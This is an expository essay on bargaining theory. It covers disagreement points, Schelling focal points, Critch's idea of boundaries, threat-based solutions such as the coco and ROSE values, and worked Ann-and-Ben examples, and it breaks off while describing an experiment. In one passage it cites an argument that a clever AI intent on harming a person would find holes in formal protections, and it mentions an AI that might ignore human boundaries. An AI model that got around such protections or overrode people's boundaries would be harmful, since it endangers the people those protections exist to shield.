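# Respect for boundaries as a disagreement point and focal point in bargaining

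## Bargaining, disagreement points, focal points and boundaries

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from cooperating negotiate how to share that gain. What they agree on depends partly on what each would get without an agreement, which game theorists call the disagreement point. Often nobody disputes what that is. If a buyer turns down the price of a house, she keeps her money and the seller keeps the house. The disagreement point is less clear when two states quarrel over a province, because one of them might invade if negotiations fail.

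For such cases, Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, an essay on an AI safety research forum, proposed using boundaries, meaning the skins, fences and borders that living things and their societies keep around themselves. If talks fail, each party withdraws behind its own boundary, unharmed. In more ambitious versions of the idea, very different kinds of agent would converge on respect for boundaries as a common rule, and even civilizations with no contact might share it. These ideas draw on theories of bargaining and of how people coordinate.

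### The bargaining problem

The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its standard form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who could collaborate in more than one way, and asked how much the chance to bargain should be worth to each. In the modern statement (Kibris 2008), a bargaining problem consists of the feasible payoffs (every pair of payoffs that some agreement would produce) and the disagreement point (the pair that results if there is no agreement).

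The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. Like a temperature scale, a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Nash set zero at "no cooperation", so every other number measures a gain over having no deal.

He then set conditions for a solution. The parties should not settle on an agreement if another would make both better off. If their situations are perfectly symmetrical, they should gain equally, which expresses equal bargaining skill. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The only rule that meets these conditions for every choice of units is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Economists call this rule the Nash bargaining solution.

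The proof takes the agreement with the largest product of gains and rescales both utilities so that each party gains 1 from it. No feasible agreement can then offer gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with the chosen agreement by lottery and reach a product above 1, which is the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large symmetrical square with one side on the line where the gains sum to 2. Within the square, the conditions require a gain of 1 each. Shrinking the square back to the feasible set removes only options that the parties did not choose, so the solution is still a gain of 1 each.

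Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours who can make 100 by working together. Alone, each behind a fence, Ann makes 30 and Ben makes 10. The surplus, meaning what an agreement adds to the sum of their no-deal payoffs, is 100 − (30 + 10) = 60. If Ann receives *x*, Ben receives 100 − *x*, and the product of their gains is

(*x* − 30)(90 − *x*),

which is largest halfway between 30 and 90, at *x* = 60. Ann gets 60, Ben gets 40, and each is 30 better off than without a deal. Nash showed that whenever money can stand in for utility on both sides, the solution gives both parties the same money profit. The rule then comes down to starting from the disagreement point and splitting the surplus evenly.

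### What a different disagreement point does

Now keep the 100 and change only what happens if Ann and Ben fail to agree.

| If talks fail | Ann's no-deal payoff | Ben's no-deal payoff | Surplus | Deal (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone behind a fence | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60, 40 |
| Neither can make anything alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| Ben takes 20 of Ann's 30 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40, 60 |

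In the last row, Ann's share falls from 60 to 40 although the joint project is as productive as before. Ben does not have to take anything for this to happen, as long as both of them expect that he would if they made no deal. In general, Ann receives 50 plus half the difference between her no-deal payoff and Ben's, so anyone arguing about the disagreement point is also arguing about the terms of the deal.

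Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives a similar example of a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so equally patient bargainers would probably agree on £60,000. Muthoo then supposes that the talks might break down because the housing market picks up, in which case Aruna would make a profit of £3,000 elsewhere and Mohan £7,000. The price must now lie between £53,000 and £63,000, and an even split gives £58,000. If Aruna's profit elsewhere were £8,000, the range would start at £58,000 and an even split would give £60,500.

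Not every alternative has this effect. Muthoo distinguishes an inside option, which a party enjoys while the disagreement lasts, from an outside option, which ends the talks for good. An outside option matters only if it beats what the party would already get from the deal. If Mohan is going to pay £60,000 anyway, another buyer's offer of £59,000 does not help Aruna, because Mohan knows she would not take it.

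If working alone were only an exit from the talks, Ann and Ben would split the 100 evenly if they were equally patient. Each would get 50, which is more than the 30 Ann or the 10 Ben could make alone, so neither could credibly threaten to leave. The 60–40 deal requires either that Ann keeps making 30 and Ben 10 until they agree, or that the talks may collapse by chance and leave them with those amounts. Living within one's own boundaries seems to fit this reading of the numbers reasonably well, but that is an assumption.

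### Why equilibrium leaves so much open

The Nash solution takes the disagreement point as given. To predict what the parties would do without a deal, game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. As Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to do something else, so the prediction would undermine itself. The concept is a powerful tool when a game has a single equilibrium, but many games have several.

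A game can have more equilibria when it is repeated. In one of Myerson's examples, a version of the prisoners' dilemma, two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. Each gets a payoff of 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. Played once, the game has only one equilibrium, mutual aggression, because each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does.

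Suppose instead that the game goes on indefinitely, and that both players stay friendly until someone is aggressive, after which both are aggressive for ever. A player who turns aggressive first gains 20 once and loses 10 in every later round. Staying friendly is therefore better for anyone who values a payoff in the next round at more than two-thirds of the same payoff now. If both players do, lasting friendliness is an equilibrium, though lasting aggression is still one too.

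Players can also sustain lopsided arrangements. Suppose both players are friendly in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth one is aggressive while the other submits. The favoured player averages 35 and the other 22.5. A patient player will accept 22.5 because it is still better than the 20 that follows a breakdown.

Results of this type are called folk theorems. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define the terms in their course slides, *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*. A player's minmax value is the most that player can get when all the others act to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. A set of payoffs is enforceable if everyone gets at least their minmax value, and feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes would produce it. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that are both enforceable and feasible. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk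 Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extended the point from payoffs to conduct. Even a stricter form of equilibrium places almost no restriction on what an observer might see the players do over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game.

The floor in these theorems is what Ann could secure while others did their worst to her, which may be far less than the 30 she makes undisturbed. Repeated dealings are therefore compatible with both respect for boundaries and regular tribute. Something besides the payoffs has to determine which outcome occurs.

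Myerson illustrates this with two imaginary islands where people meet in pairs every day. If both are friendly they get 50 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. On one island everybody expects friendliness, and on the other everybody expects aggression. The inhabitants of both islands are equally rational and face the same payoffs, but anyone on the second island who tried being friendly alone would get 0 instead of 20.

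### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling offered an account of what selects the outcome. In a well-known puzzle from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), you and another person must meet in New York City, but you have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. In what Schelling called an unscientific sample, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when he also asked for a time.

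Such an answer is a focal point, or Schelling point. People choose it because it stands out when they are trying to match each other's choices without communicating. It need not be the first thing that comes to mind. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes a study, co-written by the economist Robert Sugden, in which people had to name a year, or a city in England. When asked for whatever came to mind, many gave their birth year or home town. When they were paid for matching answers, most gave London and the then-current year, 1990.

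Focal points can work even when interests conflict. Schelling had pairs of people choose heads or tails. If both chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed, and a mismatch paid nothing. Matching on heads paid B less than matching on tails, but 15 of 22 people in B's position chose heads. In another of his games, two commanders had to draw the same dividing line on a map or else fight. Fourteen of 22 people on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew it along the river. Fifteen people who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

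Schelling thought that focal points matter even when people can talk. In most negotiations there is a range of deals that both sides would accept rather than have none, and each side knows that the other could be pushed a little further. They need a stopping place from which neither expects the other to retreat. A conspicuous one is easier to defend than those nearby because a side that retreats from it has no other obvious place to stop.

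Different groups find different answers conspicuous. Schelling took his sample in New Haven, and many of his respondents were Yale students. He recalled in an interview, *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman 2005), that men and women in New England mostly attended separate colleges at the time, that couples often met in New York, and that their trains all came into Grand Central. He said later students "almost never" answered Grand Central.

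What stands out also depends on how the problem is described. When Schelling asked two people to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating, and told them that their incomes were $100 and $150, most settled on $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to equal shares. Ann and Ben face the same difficulty, because an equal division of the 100, an equal division of the surplus (60–40) and a division in proportion to what each makes alone (75–25) all stand out. We couldn't tell which of these they would choose just from the fact that fences are conspicuous.

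The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to avoid such contingency with a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling replied that any theorist could regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing once everybody had accepted it. The same caution applies to claims that a particular rule is the natural one for all agents.

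### Boundaries

A boundary here is a physical or conventional layer that separates an agent and what it controls from others. Critch's examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. He meant the separation to be a real feature of the world, not just an arbitrary rule or wholly a matter of the living system's own opinion. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out in a comment on the essay that researchers in other fields had long studied such boundaries. Critch agreed, but replied that the idea had still not properly reached economics and game theory.

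Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch gives the example of a man who wants to hug his boss in a culture where people do not touch each other uninvited. He can still have the hug, but he has to ask first. Respect in this sense still allows trade, visits and joint projects, and Ann and Ben can take down the fence between them if both want to.

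Nash built this kind of protection into his bargaining problem by treating a case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and if they fail to trade, Bill still has his book and Jack still has his pen. Critch in effect asks what could justify Nash's assumption, since a fallback is a fixed reference point only if something protects it from the negotiation, especially from threats.

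Respect for boundaries is a weaker condition than the one Nash assumed. Ann could ruin Ben's income without setting foot on his land, by selling better vegetables to his customers. A ban on crossing fences would keep his no-deal payoff at 10 only to the extent that this payoff depends on what is inside his fence.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of boundaries in bargaining tend to run together three claims that need separate tests.

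- **Boundaries set the disagreement point.** When parties bargain, the relevant no-deal outcome is what each can do for itself behind its own boundary. For Ann and Ben, this means that 30 and 10 are the right numbers to start from.
- **Boundaries are focal among diverse agents.** Agents with different bodies, histories and aims, each looking for a rule that the others will also pick, would settle on respect for boundaries.
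- **The norm is shared without contact.** Agents that can never signal to or affect one another would each adopt the rule, because each can reason that the others would adopt it. Writers on the subject call this an acausal norm. Critch touched on the idea when he asked whether agents would have chosen to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, that is, before knowing which party they would turn out to be.

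Any of these can hold or fail without the others. A court and a police force could make 30 and 10 the disagreement point for Ann and Ben even if no alien would think of a fence. Even if every agent in the universe saw the fence as the obvious line, Ben might still climb over it when talks broke down if he were strong enough to profit, because a prominent line helps people who want to coordinate, and he may not want to.

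A rule that is focal among agents who meet need not be shared by agents who never do. Agents who meet can learn one another's habits, as the Yale students had learned where couples met. Isolated civilizations might still all derive the rule from the same argument, but they would then not be relying on its prominence. Even if they all followed the rule toward strangers beyond their reach, any of them might treat a weaker neighbour differently.

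## The argument that boundaries set the disagreement point

The argument starts from the fact that utility scales have no natural zero. Critch sees this as a gap in the theory, because a bargaining solution has to measure gains from some starting point, and Ann's preferences don't determine one.

Like Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Critch also mentions, measures gains from a fixed disagreement point. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could hope to gain, and for Ann and Ben it also gives 60–40. Critch notes one exception, the "coco" (cooperative/competitive) solution, but objects that it assumes people can transfer utility to one another, which raises the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's. In the comments, John Wentworth replied that the parties need only money, or something like it, and stakes small enough that an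 extra unit is always worth about the same to them. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the stakes in the games that matter most were too large for that.

A fixed disagreement point also must not change during the talks. Critch describes a business negotiation in which one side makes an unacceptable threat. The other side may go to the police instead of going home, so the first side's no-deal payoff depends on how it behaved during the talks. Suppose Ben threatens to burn down Ann's shed, and Ann will have him fined 10 if the talks fail. His no-deal payoff drops from 10 to 0, and an even split of the surplus now gives Ann 65 and Ben 35.

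Critch points out that Nash had acknowledged the difficulty by 1953. It also appears in practical writing on negotiation, where a party's fallback is called its BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius warned in *BATNAs in negotiation* that the common description of this alternative as independent of the other side can be misleading.

Critch therefore thinks the parties need a safe place to walk away to, which for many people is their home. Norms such as minding your own business, or letting people do as they like in their own homes, make bargaining simpler everywhere else, because both sides know that if they fail to agree, each will go home and get on with their own life.

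So far, the argument supports some kind of protection, but not boundaries in particular. If Ben could irrevocably commit to taking 20 of Ann's 30 whenever talks failed, the fallback would be just as fixed, at 10 for Ann and 30 for Ben. Critch still needs a reason why the protection would follow boundaries, and he looks for one in whatever protections exist before the talks begin.

He describes his account of disagreement points as an uncontroversial overview of established research, but he labels the part that brings in boundaries "research ideas". That part consists of three questions to ask about the parties, in order, until the answer to one is yes, and it contains no theorem.

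### Walls, customs and hypothetical agreements

Critch first asks whether a strong physical boundary already separates the parties. If so, each can disengage and use whatever they have on their own side of it. No other protection on his list is as firm, because a wall that Ben can't climb keeps him out whatever his intentions, and Ann doesn't need to know what they are.

A boundary's strength depends on what the other party can do, though, so the wall may be useless once Ben buys a ladder. *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, an essay on formal rules for protecting a person from an AI system, similarly argues that even if designers patched every hole humans can find, a clever AI that wanted to hurt the person would be very good at finding others.

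Ann also needs enough inside the wall to live on. The commenter romeostevensit remarked that boundaries typically need holes to be useful, and a cell or a household that let nothing in would not last long. If Ann's 30 depends on a road across Ben's land, he can close the road without touching her wall. Another commenter asked whether there is a boundary between a cell and its mitochondria, the structures that supply it with energy. A mitochondrion has a membrane, but it can't leave and live on its own, so the membrane gives it no useful fallback.

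Where no wall is strong enough, Critch asks whether an existing social convention protects the boundary. If one does, a low fence can protect the boundary as well as a high one. One commenter on Critch's essay compared this to the economist David Friedman's account of property, in which people defend such lines by retaliating against those who cross them. This protection depends on the people around Ben and on his expecting a penalty for crossing, such as losing his neighbours' business or a visit from the police, even in the middle of a quarrel.

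Conventions also vary. If local custom lets the stronger household collect part of its neighbour's harvest, that custom is also a convention, and it sets the disagreement point.

If there is no convention either, Critch asks whether the parties would have decided behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries. If so, he suggests, they might in effect have agreed already, without any contact. This guarantee is by far the weakest, because nobody enforces it and Ben, who now knows he is Ben, may see no reason to keep a promise he would have made only before he knew who he was.

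It is also not obvious that they would have agreed. Suppose two people behind the veil each have an even chance of becoming Ann or Ben and expect always to reach a deal. If Ben must respect the fence when talks fail, the deal gives Ann 60 and Ben 40, and if he may take 20 of Ann's income, those shares are reversed. Both rules give each person an even chance of 60 or 40, so neither person has a reason to prefer one rule. A risk-averse person would prefer a fallback that left both with nothing, because the deal would then be 50–50.

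Respecting the fence is the better choice when conflict causes losses. Talks sometimes collapse, raiding and guarding use up resources, and people may work less if others can take what they make. These are good reasons for human neighbours to respect fences. To extend the conclusion to other agents, someone would have to show that conflict causes losses for them too.

Even then, the parties must already know which boundaries they are agreeing to respect, and they must keep the agreement after they learn how strong they are. Without walls and customs, the argument assumes much of what it is meant to show.

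### Why a protective convention might spread

Critch's questions don't explain why a society would have a convention that protects boundaries instead of one that permits tribute. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023), an essay that builds on his, offers a reason, using poker as one example. In "angle shooting", a player deceives others to get information, for instance by pretending to call a bet without putting in the full amount. If the rest of the table lets this pass, the essay recommends leaving to find a table where people keep the norms. Honest players would then gather at honest tables, which would do better than the tables they had left, much as cooperation can outdo defection in a repeated prisoners' dilemma.

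The argument relies on players being able to leave. A player can walk out with her chips because nobody will stop her, so she already has a protected fallback. But Ann can't take her land to a better neighbourhood. The comparison with the repeated prisoners' dilemma gives the argument less support than the essay implies, since lasting aggression is an equilibrium of that game too.

The essay also appeals to active inference, a theory in which agents that persist are those that keep surprises small. Crossing a boundary upsets the predictions of whoever is behind it, so agents should do better where people respect boundaries. This seems right about burglary, but it doesn't cover predictable violations, such as a neighbour taking a third of the harvest every October.

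Another of its examples, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, involves a different kind of boundary, one around a person's thoughts. You are selling a computer and want between $500 and $800. The buyer would pay between $400 and $600, and you might normally settle on $550. If the buyer is good at reading people and notices that you are already happy with the offer, he can push the price down. Getting past that boundary leaves you worse off, but it doesn't change your payoff without a deal, because you would still have the computer. A bargainer can therefore need boundaries for reasons other than protecting the disagreement point.

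### Badly drawn boundaries

One commenter on Critch's essay asked when a boundary should be disregarded. The commenter thought that many existing boundaries were arbitrary and needed to be violated, including almost all software patents and national borders that don't match what the people living there want. If a new political system arose that was hundreds of times richer than the United States and more democratically legitimate, would anyone expect it to recognise the old borders?

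The replies conceded that the problem was real. One added that people often announce they are "setting a boundary" to manipulate others into respecting a spurious one.

Ben can improve his bargaining position by moving the boundary instead of crossing it. Suppose Ann makes 20 of her 30 from an orchard, and Ben persuades everyone that the orchard is on his side. Without a deal, Ann would then get 10 and Ben 30, so the deal gives Ann 40 and Ben 60, the same split as if Ben were going to steal the fruit.

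*“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023) gives part of an answer. It argues that crossing a line somebody demands others respect is not necessarily crossing a boundary in Critch's sense, which has to be a real layer between a living system and its surroundings. This distinction excludes mere announcements and probably patents. It helps less with national borders, which Critch includes among his examples even though long stretches of many are little more than lines that governments have agreed to enforce.

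Critch himself observes that wars are almost entirely about violating existing boundaries and deciding where new ones will run. States that are fighting over where a border should be can't also use that border as the starting point for bargaining.

### When one failed bargain leads to another

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's essay, suggested that when talks fail the parties may escalate in steps, rather than each going home. They first try to strike a bargain that violates neither side's boundaries. If they can't, they move a step towards conflict, and may then try to bargain again from behind tighter and less comfortable boundaries. If that fails too, they escalate again. Ann might fall back from her garden fence to her front door, and then to her own body.

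At the far end of Nesov's ladder, the agents can no longer judge how good or bad an outcome is, and he thought it unclear what would happen after that. He also distinguished violating boundaries from producing a bad outcome. He thought an AI could in theory ignore every human boundary and still produce the best possible world for humanity, but that this was almost certainly impossible in practice.

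Nesov gave no numbers, but a ladder can change the terms of the first deal. Suppose that if talks at the fence fail, Ben will seize 20 of Ann's 30, and the quarrel will reduce what they can make together from 100 to 80. Their second bargain would start from 10 for Ann and 30 for Ben, and an even split of the surplus of 40 would give Ann 30 and Ben 50. If both foresee this, 30 and 50 become the no-deal payoffs for the first bargain. Splitting that bargain's surplus of 20 evenly gives Ann 40 and Ben 60. Ben gets the same terms as if the fence had not existed, without having to cross it.

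Sebenius allows for sequences like this, since he also criticised early accounts of the BATNA for seeming to imply that the alternative to an agreement could not be another agreement. For Ann, this means the fence protects her share only if she and Ben both expect it to hold after the talks have failed, and Ben's good behaviour during the talks does not affect the result.

### Moralities that demand harm

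The longest objection in the comments on Critch's essay concerns people who would find mutual withdrawal intolerable. The commenter imagined humans negotiating over what a powerful AI should do. Steve believes that most people are heretics who deserve eternal torture, and he would consider an AI that left them unpunished a moral abomination. Bob does not want a clever AI to hurt him as much as it can. Any fallback either includes torturing Bob or doesn't, so one of the two will always reject it.

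According to the commenter, a veil of ignorance would not help, because Steve's conviction is central to who he is. A veil that removed it would turn him into someone the original Steve would find abhorrent. No fallback could satisfy everyone like Steve, since two such people may regard each other as heretics.

Nash's model does not require anyone to approve of the disagreement point, which may be terrible for everyone. If a wall or a police force protects Bob, then Bob's safety is part of the disagreement point whatever Steve thinks of it. The objection is stronger against the hypothetical agreement behind the veil, which needs Steve's consent. It also applies to the idea of going home, which assumes that people don't make each other worse off by staying in their own houses. Steve cares about what happens inside Bob's house, so Bob can make him worse off just by living there in peace.

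If Steve would put up with unpunished heretics in return for enough of something else, he and Bob can still find a deal that suits them both, although Bob may have to give up a lot. The commenter imagines someone who would refuse any offer, and argues that such people are common because the belief about heretics appears across cultures and periods. But many people who have professed the belief might still accept some compromise. Even so, a single person who refused every compromise would rule out unanimous agreement.

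The commenter proposed that an acceptable AI would have to give each person meaningful influence over whether it adopts preferences about that person. Bob could then block Steve's wish to see him tortured. This comes close to putting a boundary around everyone, and the commenter thought Critch's concept might fit the proposal well. But Steve would never have agreed to it, so protecting Bob needs a justification other than everyone's consent.

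## How bargaining theory treats threats

Critch wants a fallback that neither party can shift by threatening the other. The standard theory of threats doesn't provide one, because it lets each party choose its own fallback based on how that choice will affect the eventual deal. It also doesn't distinguish between walking away and destroying the other party's property.

### Committing to a threat

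Nash's first paper on bargaining took the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the analysis to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. These two commitments set the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain as in the first paper. Nash assumed that they could enforce any deal they reached. Their threats must also be binding, because once talks fail, a party would often rather not carry out its threat.

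Suppose Ben can wreck Ann's yard, which would leave her with nothing and him 5 worse off. If he commits to doing this whenever talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (30, 10) to (0, 5). The surplus is now 95, so an even split gives Ann 47.5 and Ben 52.5. Ben is 12.5 better off than under the 60–40 deal.

Ben's threat works even though carrying it out would hurt him, because any threat that would cost Ann more than it costs Ben improves his terms. Ann should also commit to a threat if she can destroy Ben's income of 10 at a cost of 5 to herself. Both would then have −5 without a deal, so they would agree to a 50–50 split. Ann would recover 2.5 of the 12.5 she lost, but if talks broke down, both would be worse off than if neither had made a threat.

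Nash treated the parties' options as "abstract objects without special qualities", so his model doesn't mark which ones cross someone's boundary. A boundary can affect the model only by changing the options or their payoffs, for example if Ann's wall is so high that Ben can't wreck her yard.

### The coco value

When the parties can pay each other in money, a short formula called the coco value gives the result of this contest of threats. Critch mentioned it as an exception to the need for a fixed disagreement point. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) derives it by splitting any two-person game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, each player receives half of their total payoff, so both want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half of the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the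 other's loss. A player's coco value is the highest payoff they can get in the cooperative part plus their payoff in the competitive part when both play optimally.

Write *M* for the largest total that Ann and Ben can make together. Write *v* for the value of the competitive game in which Ann tries to make her payoff minus Ben's as large as possible and Ben tries to make it as small as possible. Then

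Ann gets (*M* + *v*)/2 and Ben gets (*M* − *v*)/2.

Here *M* is 100. If Ben has to stay behind his fence, *v* is 30 − 10 = 20 and the deal is 60–40. If he can wreck the yard, he can lower *v* to −5, and the formula again gives 47.5–52.5.

The example in the 2011 note is less hostile. Its players can make at most 680 together, in an outcome that pays the first player 600 and the second 80. In the competitive game, the first player can secure a lead of 200. The coco value is therefore 440 for the first player and 240 for the second, which they reach by choosing the outcome worth 680 and having the first player pay the second 160. Without a deal they would get 300 and 100, with each making the choice that pays them most given the other's choice. The formula doesn't require either player to be spiteful, though it allows them to be.

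Kalai and Kalai showed in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, coincide for two fully informed people who can transfer utility, so the coco value is hard to dismiss as an eccentric rule.

For larger groups, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) starts from the axiom that all players receive the same amount if no group of them has an effective threat. By that standard, even Ann's 60 in the peaceful case depends on her threat to go home and make 30 while Ben makes only 10. Withdrawal therefore counts as a threat in the same way vandalism does.

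### Requiring fallbacks to be equilibria

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety forums, objects that the coco value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other, even if nobody uses them. If Ben gains an option that he doesn't care about but that Ann would pay $1,000 to avoid, he can demand $500 for not using it.

The coco value is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of conditions, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Diffractor rejects the condition that gaining more options should never leave a player worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a wheel lets the opponent demand that the car's driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves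 her worse off.

The proof that leads to the coco value relies on this condition. In the first step, a player can do nothing except carry out the threat, so a sensible opponent would pay to avoid it. In the second, the player gets all their other options back and should therefore receive no less than before. Diffractor rejects the second step. Ann might pay a great deal if an accident of nature were bound to make Ben wreck her yard, but that doesn't mean she should pay as much when he could stay at home.

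Diffractor instead requires the fallbacks to form an equilibrium, so that neither party would want to change its fallback if the talks failed. Ben makes 10 at home and only 5 if he wrecks the yard, so wrecking it cannot be his fallback. The disagreement point returns to (30, 10), and the deal returns to 60–40.

Now suppose Ben can steal from Ann at a profit. He takes 25 from her, loses 10 of it on the way home and keeps 15, which leaves Ann with 5 and Ben with 25. If Ann can do nothing about it, theft is his best response to failed talks, so it passes Diffractor's test. Splitting the surplus of 70 evenly then gives Ann 40 and Ben 60. Ruling out empty threats therefore excludes crossings that Ben would make only out of spite, but he needs some other reason not to make profitable ones.

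Diffractor also points out two gaps in the proposal. One concerns groups of three or more. The usual method for dividing a surplus among them gives each person a share based on what they add to each coalition they might join. That requires knowing what a coalition could earn on its own, which depends on whether the outsiders are fighting it, fighting each other or working together.

The other gap is that a game can have many equilibria, and the proposal has no rule for picking a fair one. Diffractor allows correlated equilibria, in which the parties follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and nobody gains by disobeying it. These are easier to compute than ordinary equilibria, but there are usually more of them.

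*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* is relevant to neighbours who deal with each other for years. It studies negotiations in which the parties play a further game in every period without an agreement. If they are patient enough, there may be many equilibria, and in some the parties delay agreement even though both are rational and fully informed. Other negotiations of this kind have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement.

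A commenter on Diffractor's essay suggested setting the disagreement point at whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down. People would then have little reason to reject the resulting deal and fight instead. But as the commenter saw, nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid. The best available evidence might come from cases where talks fail.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another rule, the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two people it works like this:

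1. A coin toss decides who commits first. Say it is Ann.
2. Ann assumes that Ben will respond by doing whatever is best for himself. She looks for the commitment that lets her pay him just enough to do what is best for their total instead, while she keeps as much as possible.
3. Ben offers Ann the amount she could have extracted in that way. In return, they choose the outcome with the largest total, and he keeps the rest.
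4. The ROSE value is each person's average over the two results of the coin toss.

If *S*<sub>A</sub> is the most Ann could extract by moving first, and *S*<sub>B</sub> is the most Ben could, then Ann receives (*M* + *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/2 and Ben receives the rest of *M*. This is the coco formula with extractable surplus in place of the difference in payoffs.

To apply it to Ann and Ben, we assume they could agree on any division of the 100. With secure fences, Ann could extract everything except the 10 that Ben makes alone, so *S*<sub>A</sub> is 90. Ben could extract everything except the 30 that Ann makes alone, so *S*<sub>B</sub> is 70. The result is 60 for Ann and 40 for Ben.

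The rule was designed to make certain threats worthless. If Ben has a button that destroys 30 of Ann's payoff whether she agrees or refuses, pressing it gives her no more reason to agree, so Ben cannot use it to extract more from her.

Real threats are usually conditional, though, and Diffractor concedes that the ROSE value does not stop these. If Ben moves first and commits to wrecking the yard only if Ann refuses to give him everything, refusing leaves her with nothing. *S*<sub>B</sub> rises to 100, and Ann's share falls to 45. That is less than the 47.5 she gets under the coco value, because the ROSE calculation never penalizes Ben for a threat he doesn't carry out.

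The ROSE value has an advantage when threats are more severe, because it limits the gain from a threat to what there is to win, however much harm the threat could do. Suppose Ben could do 200 of damage to Ann at the same cost of 5. Under the coco value, she would have to give him the whole 100 and another 37.5 of her own money. Under the ROSE value, she would still get 45, since Ben cannot extract more than the 100 they are dividing.

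| What Ben can do if talks fail | No-deal payoffs if he does it (Ann, Ben) | Coco value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only go home | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Wreck the yard at a loss | 0, 5 | 47.5, 52.5 | 60, 40 | 45, 55 |
| Steal at a profit | 5, 25 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |

All the rules treat profitable theft alike. One defender of the ROSE value thought this was right, because people who find an action that would make them 10 better off should end up 10 better off, and it is reasonable to pay them not to take it. On that view, Ben's ability to steal is an asset like any other. But Ben gains more than this defence suggests, since stealing would earn him 15 and threatening to steal improves his deal by 20.

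Bargaining problems without money can also have several ROSE solutions. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over which one to choose, and expected the differences between them to shrink quickly with each round, but had not proved this. A critic replied that one stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small difference that remained.

Another objection is that the ROSE value can leave an honest producer almost unpaid. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he has no use for and can only give to Alice or throw away. By the ROSE value, Alice owes him about a cent. Bob could protect himself by phoning her before he bakes, when he would still have to spend $1 on ingredients and she would have to promise him $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she could promise $2.02 on the condition that she does. But most bakers can't take orders for every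 loaf. The ROSE value treats Bob's refusal to hand over his bread much as it treats a threat to destroy something of Alice's. A rule based on boundaries would distinguish the two because the loaf belongs to Bob.

### Committing in advance

Diffractor dismissed spiteful threats, arguing that Ben would not want to carry them out. A commenter replied that this assumes updateless decision theory is wrong. Under that theory, an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, even when following it no longer benefits the agent. An updateless Ben would follow the policy that gets him the better deal, rather than wait for the talks to fail and then decide whether wrecking the yard was worth 5. If Ann gives in to threats, a policy of carrying them out gets him 52.5 instead of 40, so his threat is credible.

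The commenter added that requiring an equilibrium gives bargainers a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. If Ben came to enjoy wrecking yards, wrecking one would be his best response to failed talks. The commenter did not consider this a strong argument, because people may also gain from misrepresenting or changing their preferences under the coco value.

Ann can have a policy too. If she never pays more because of a threat, and Ben knows this before he commits, he gains nothing by threatening her. If Ben commits first and Ann knows it, she does better by paying. If neither can see the other's policy, he may wreck the yard while she refuses to pay, as in a game of chicken. The outcome therefore depends largely on who can commit first and what the other can observe. Diffractor's coin toss treats both parties evenly, but it does not establish who would really move first.

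*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) reports an experiment on spiteful threats that nobody could commit to in advance. Pairs of strangers had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens online. If they failed, each received a known payoff of between 30 and 60 tokens. In some groups, one player could then reduce the other's payoff to nothing, but this cut their own to 9.

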